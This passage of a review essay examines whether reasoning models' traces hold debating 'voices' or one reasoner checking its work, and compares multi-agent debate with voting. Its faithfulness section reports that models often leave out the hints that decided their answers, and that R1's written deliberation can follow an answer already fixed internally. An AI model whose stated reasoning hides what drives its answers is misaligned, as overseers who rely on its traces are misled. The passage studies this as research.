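Shu and colleagues report that the models trained to use dialogue outperformed monologue models on the more complex combinations of questions. This gives some support to the idea that explicit roles can help, and on harder problems than Countdown. But these prompts contained many questions, and giving each one its own scene or speaker may simply keep the work organised. QwQ-32B wrote only about 3% more for ten AIME problems than for one, so much of its decline probably came from reasoning less about each one. Dialogue could help there by making the model address every question in turn, without any debate about the answers.

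Kim and colleagues present QwQ-32B as one of their two main examples of a society of thought, but Shu and colleagues use it as their example of a monologue, treating its repeated "Wait..." and its jumps between ideas as a sign of poor concentration. In one of their examples, QwQ-32B goes back and forth over the same four-step synthesis that Kim and colleagues chose to illustrate R1's internal debate, then moves on because it is taking too long. Evidently, a change of perspective can either help a model check its reasoning or keep it from finishing a line of thought.

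*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a more recent method, which trains a model on real disagreements among its own answers. The model answers each problem several times independently, earning +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The method discards problems on which all the attempts earn the same reward, because these give the model nothing to learn from and no opposing answers to compare. The model then learns to judge between the conflicting answers that remain. This training is meant to prepare it for debates with other models and to improve its work alone.

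The opposing views here are complete solutions that the model reached separately. In a single trace, however, each objection is influenced by the earlier text it objects to, so a second voice may repeat the first one's mistake. The step-120 trace did this when it retried sums that had already failed.

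## Is it a society of voices, or one reasoner checking its work?

The evidence better fits one reasoner checking its work than a society of differing voices. The experiments by Kim and colleagues don't rule out a society, but when researchers tested assigned personas and debate in other settings, the personas usually lowered accuracy and debate rarely did better than a simple vote. A more sceptical view is that the conversational wording is a habit with little connection to the answer. That view fits easy questions fairly well but hard ones poorly.

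On the society account, the differences between voices do the work: a sceptical voice catches a mistake because it approaches the problem differently from the voice that made it. On the single-reasoner account, "but wait" is what anyone might write when working alone, and the useful part is the check that follows. On the learned-style account, the model picked up such phrases from human text, and training strengthened them along with whatever really helps. The accounts predict different results if someone edits the traces:

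| Change to the trace | Society of voices | One reasoner | Learned style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the voices more alike but keep every check | accuracy falls | little change | little change |
| Remove the checks but keep the conversational wording | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | little change |

Nobody appears to have published either test on DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. The closest result comes from banning words such as "wait" and "but", which only slightly reduced QwQ-32B's accuracy in competition mathematics. The model could still check its work without those words, so the result is evidence against the importance of the wording but not of the checks.

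### What the authors leave open

Kim and colleagues write that their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. They add that the distinction may be unclear even for humans, since some theories hold that individual minds develop by simulating conversation. But both options include a simulated social exchange, and they don't consider the simpler possibility that one reasoner uses conversational phrases without simulating anyone.

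The paper's causal claim is more cautious. It is that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal" and may instead be part of how the model searches for solutions. This is consistent with the single-reasoner account. If checking helps, and the model checks its work by raising objections, then those objections are part of the mechanism even if a single reasoner raises them all.

### Do the voices resemble a good human team?

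Part of the case for a society is that Kim and colleagues think the voices resemble successful human teams, in that both vary more in extraversion and neuroticism and less in conscientiousness. They cite two works for this.

Neither work is strong support. The main findings of a 1998 study of 51 work teams, by Murray Barrick and colleagues, concern the average level of each trait in a team, not its variety. Supervisors gave higher ratings to teams whose members were, on average, more conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism, so this result favours calm teams over teams that mix calm and anxious people. A 2015 article by Abby Mello and Joan Rentsch reviews research on cognitive diversity, a much broader subject than personality.

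A 2006 meta-analysis by Miranda Peeters and colleagues, *Personality and Team Performance*, found that teams with more variation in conscientiousness performed worse, as Kim and colleagues say. But teams with more variation in agreeableness also performed somewhat worse, and variation in extraversion or emotional stability had no significant relationship with performance. Agreeableness had the second-largest increase in variation in both reasoning models. On this evidence, the models resemble a good team in conscientiousness but a worse one in agreeableness.

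One could defend the "societies of thought" paper by arguing that personality was never essential. The paper draws on Mercier and Sperber's theory, which is about people testing one another's arguments, and a model might do something similar. Once the model has written an objection, the most natural continuation is to look for the mistake, whatever character the objection seems to come from. This is a reasonable defence of internal debate, but it gives up the claim that varied personalities make the debate useful. Without that claim, the debate is hard to distinguish from one reasoner checking its work.

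### Does the written reasoning show what drives the answer?

Both the society and single-reasoner accounts assume that the text has something to do with how the model reaches its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, R1 mentioned it only 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25%. A trace might therefore contain a long discussion of every option even though an unmentioned hint determined the answer.

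Instruction-tuned models tend to be less faithful than reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, including R1 and QwQ-32B, that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than non-reasoning ones. That comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models generally more faithful, though not entirely faithful. A trace can leave out one influence and still contain steps that the model needs.

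The most relevant test uses the same release of R1 that Kim and colleagues studied. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict R1's final answer from the model's internal activity partway through a trace. They also used another language model to judge, from the text alone, whether R1 had settled on an answer. If the probe can identify the answer long before a reader can, some of the reasoning written in between did not help R1 reach it.

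On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probe was far ahead of the reader. In one example, R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted its answer with more than 90% confidence from the start. On GPQA Diamond, the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose together. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond.

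This counts against the learned-style account on hard questions. Kim and colleagues also found that perspectives conflicted most on GPQA Diamond, so R1 seems to debate most where its text matters most. But the same traces also contain a lot of ordinary calculation and recall, so the disagreements may not be the part that matters.

Boppana and colleagues measured disagreement more directly by counting the steps in R1's reasoning that showed backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation. On MMLU-Redux, these made up 4.5% of steps in most traces, but only 2.0% in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in internal belief is too strong for a twofold difference. Still, they are more common when R1's internal activity is less settled, which would be unexpected if they were only a habit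 of style.

The order of events is less clear. If objections change the model's answer, they should come before the change. But on MMLU-Redux, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common just after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, which suggests that the answer had already changed when the model wrote them. The pattern disappeared on GPQA Diamond and seemed to reverse in OpenAI's GPT-OSS model. It also depended heavily on the thresholds the researchers chose, so it doesn't yet establish whether the objections cause the changes.

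### Can text help without making sense?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating this text as thought, and cite the "societies of thought" paper as an example. They object that such analyses are often qualitative and don't establish a direct connection between what the text seems to describe and the final answer. This criticism is fair to the annotated traces but less fair to the steering and training experiments, which made a change and measured its effect, although the results of both experiments could have other explanations.

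Their best evidence comes from small models that learned to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. Models trained entirely on examples whose search steps came from other mazes solved new mazes about as well as models trained on correct examples. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed the two kinds. The consistency of the steps seemed to matter more than their meaning. In another of their experiments, language models trained on wrong intermediate steps with right final answers did better than models trained on correct steps.

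The group also asked people to rate different kinds of trace. R1's long, meandering traces were the best for training a smaller model, but people rated them the least interpretable. This is a problem for any theory that infers what helps a model from what a human reader recognises in its traces, whether a debate or a careful check.

These experiments show that a model can benefit from text that makes no sense to a reader, but not that R1's text is like that. The maze models learned to imitate search steps supplied by someone else, while R1's reinforcement learning rewarded text that R1 had written. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning on mazes raised accuracy without necessarily making the steps more valid. They concede that people may be able to read some passages as reasoning, but warn that this may be accidental and that users can't rely on it. Their main concern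 is that users will trust an answer because the text before it sounds thoughtful. They don't object to research on how the text helps the model.

An older experiment suggests a middle position. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' written reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. The benefit of writing out the reasoning didn't seem to come from extra computation alone, which supports Kim and colleagues, but it didn't seem to come from the particular phrasing either. The models were older than R1, so the result may not apply to it. If it does, the content of a trace matters more than whether it sounds like a conversation.

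### Do separate models gain from debating?

If debate helps within one reasoning trace, it might also help between models. In a typical multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The system then takes a majority vote. This usually beats a single answer, but it also uses much more computation, and the gain could come from the vote rather than the debate.

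Voting helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If three attempts at a question with two possible answers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. A fair test of debate therefore compares it with a vote among the same number of separate attempts.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine studies and found that systems whose agents communicated scored an average of 4.2 points below votes or other comparisons with similar computation. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a five-agent debate 71.5%. A vote on the answers the agents gave before reading each other's was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lowered the group's accuracy. One exception is *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026),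 which found debate slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether diversity is the deciding factor, using 23 models that anyone can download, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The paper compared this debate with a vote among nine separate attempts. The figures are average accuracy on three tests.

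| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate matched the vote on two tests and did worse on the third, while processing 3.4 times as many tokens. Giving each agent a different persona made debate less accurate. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy even more than three very different ones, so variety did not cause the drop. The models seem to have lost accuracy from playing a character at all. Some characters were odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so they are poor substitutes for the critical verifier that the judge found in R1's chemistry trace. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distinct personalities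 are what make a discussion productive.

One finding suggests that real differences between agents help. When the first vote was wrong, teams of different models corrected it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. Yet the mixed teams scored about one point lower than a simple vote among the same models.

### How talking can spread a mistake

Agents can also persuade one another to give up right answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn and colleagues found that debate sometimes lowered accuracy, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. The models often accepted a flawed argument instead of challenging it. Kim and colleagues cite this work and suggest that successful reasoning models may avoid the problem because their internal voices disagree more.

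Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of when talking helps. Suppose each round of discussion corrects a share *a* of the wrong agents and misleads a share *b* of the right ones. Accuracy then moves towards

p* = a / (a + b)

Suppose discussion corrects 30% of the agents who are wrong (*a*) and misleads 10% of those who are right (*b*). With these invented values, gains and losses balance at an accuracy of 75% (p*). A group that starts at 60% gains 12 points from corrections and loses 6 to bad arguments, so it rises to 66%. A group that starts at 90% gains 3 and loses 9, so it falls to 84%. The same habits of discussion therefore help groups that start below 75% and harm those that start above it. Both shares are fixed in this model, although real agents are probably more likely to follow a large majority.

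Working alone avoids some of this. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model that revised its answers in isolation scored 61.0% on difficult arithmetic problems, against 58.8% for debate, and used less than a third of the tokens. For a Ministral model the gap was much larger, at 48.3% against 20.7%. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked small models to attempt each problem again after the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider", and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempts corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. Repeating the attempt without the cue shouldn't raise average accuracy, so the cue probably helped, even though it introduced no second character.

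### From several models to one trace

Much of the success of multi-agent systems comes from voting on independent first answers. A single trace has no such answers, so these results don't transfer directly to it and are weak evidence for internal debate.

Their failures are also weak evidence against it. The debating agents in these studies generally followed a prompt to discuss their answers, whereas reinforcement learning had shaped how R1 uses its own text. R1 could have learned when to raise objections and which ones to ignore. The relevant comparison for a dialogue within a single trace is also an equally long monologue rather than a vote.

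Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that agents who all see the same prompt cannot add information about the answer by talking to one another. They can only make better use of what they have. The argument also applies to the voices in R1's trace. In a human team, a chemist may know something that a physicist doesn't, but R1's voices all share the same question, earlier text and network. Any benefit must come from further computation, such as recalling a fact that the first attempt missed. Writing as a sceptic or a chemist might prompt that recall, so the voices could still be useful as a way for one system to search its own knowledge.

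Even agents with different information don't always combine it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, each agent saw only part of the evidence for a four-option question. Their debate scored above a vote that used less computation, but below random guessing and below a control in which the agents read messages with mismatched content.

### What others have made of the paper

In Import AI, Jack Clark connects the paper with a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who argued that language models are best understood as simulators. On this view, a model must represent whatever would have produced a text in order to predict it well. Clark concludes that language models "are becoming alive", in the limited sense that they must simulate a world, including other minds, to solve hard problems. The simulator idea is compatible with a society of voices but doesn't favour one, because a model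 could equally well be simulating one person thinking aloud.

Clark also describes DeepSeek-V3 as a base model in which the conversational behaviours don't appear, but the study used the instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in the actual base model, before any reinforcement learning, so Clark's description makes the behaviour look more like a product of that training than it was.

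Two of the preprint's authors, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, made a stronger claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay written with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton. *Science* published it in March 2026, according to the reference list of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The essay, which appeared two months after the cautiously worded preprint, says that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks", and that the authors demonstrated this by priming and amplifying conversation.

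The experiments don't support that wording, because the researchers never intervened on R1 or QwQ-32B, the two models the sentence is about, and never tested an intervention on the science and mathematics problems where those models had their advantage. The essay also refers to a society of thought "inside every reasoning model", although the study examined two.

From this starting point, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that AI will advance through groups of people and machines, not through one enormous mind. They want developers to borrow from research on human organisations and build systems with several parallel discussions, a division of labour and deliberate conflict. Their proposals include devil's advocacy, though the preprint had cited research favouring authentic dissent. The persona experiments by Ferreira and colleagues also suggest that assigning such roles can do harm,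 at least in small models.

The essay then extends the idea to controlling AI. It compares the usual training from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and expresses doubt that this can work for billions of interacting agents. It proposes "institutional alignment" instead, which relies on defined roles and rules, much as a court relies on the roles of judge, attorney and jury, whoever fills them. A labour department's AI might, for example, audit a company's hiring algorithm for unequal effects. The proposal depends on whether the auditing system can make independent judgements, not on whether R1 contains a society. The debate studies suggest that such independence is difficult when agents share the same model and information.
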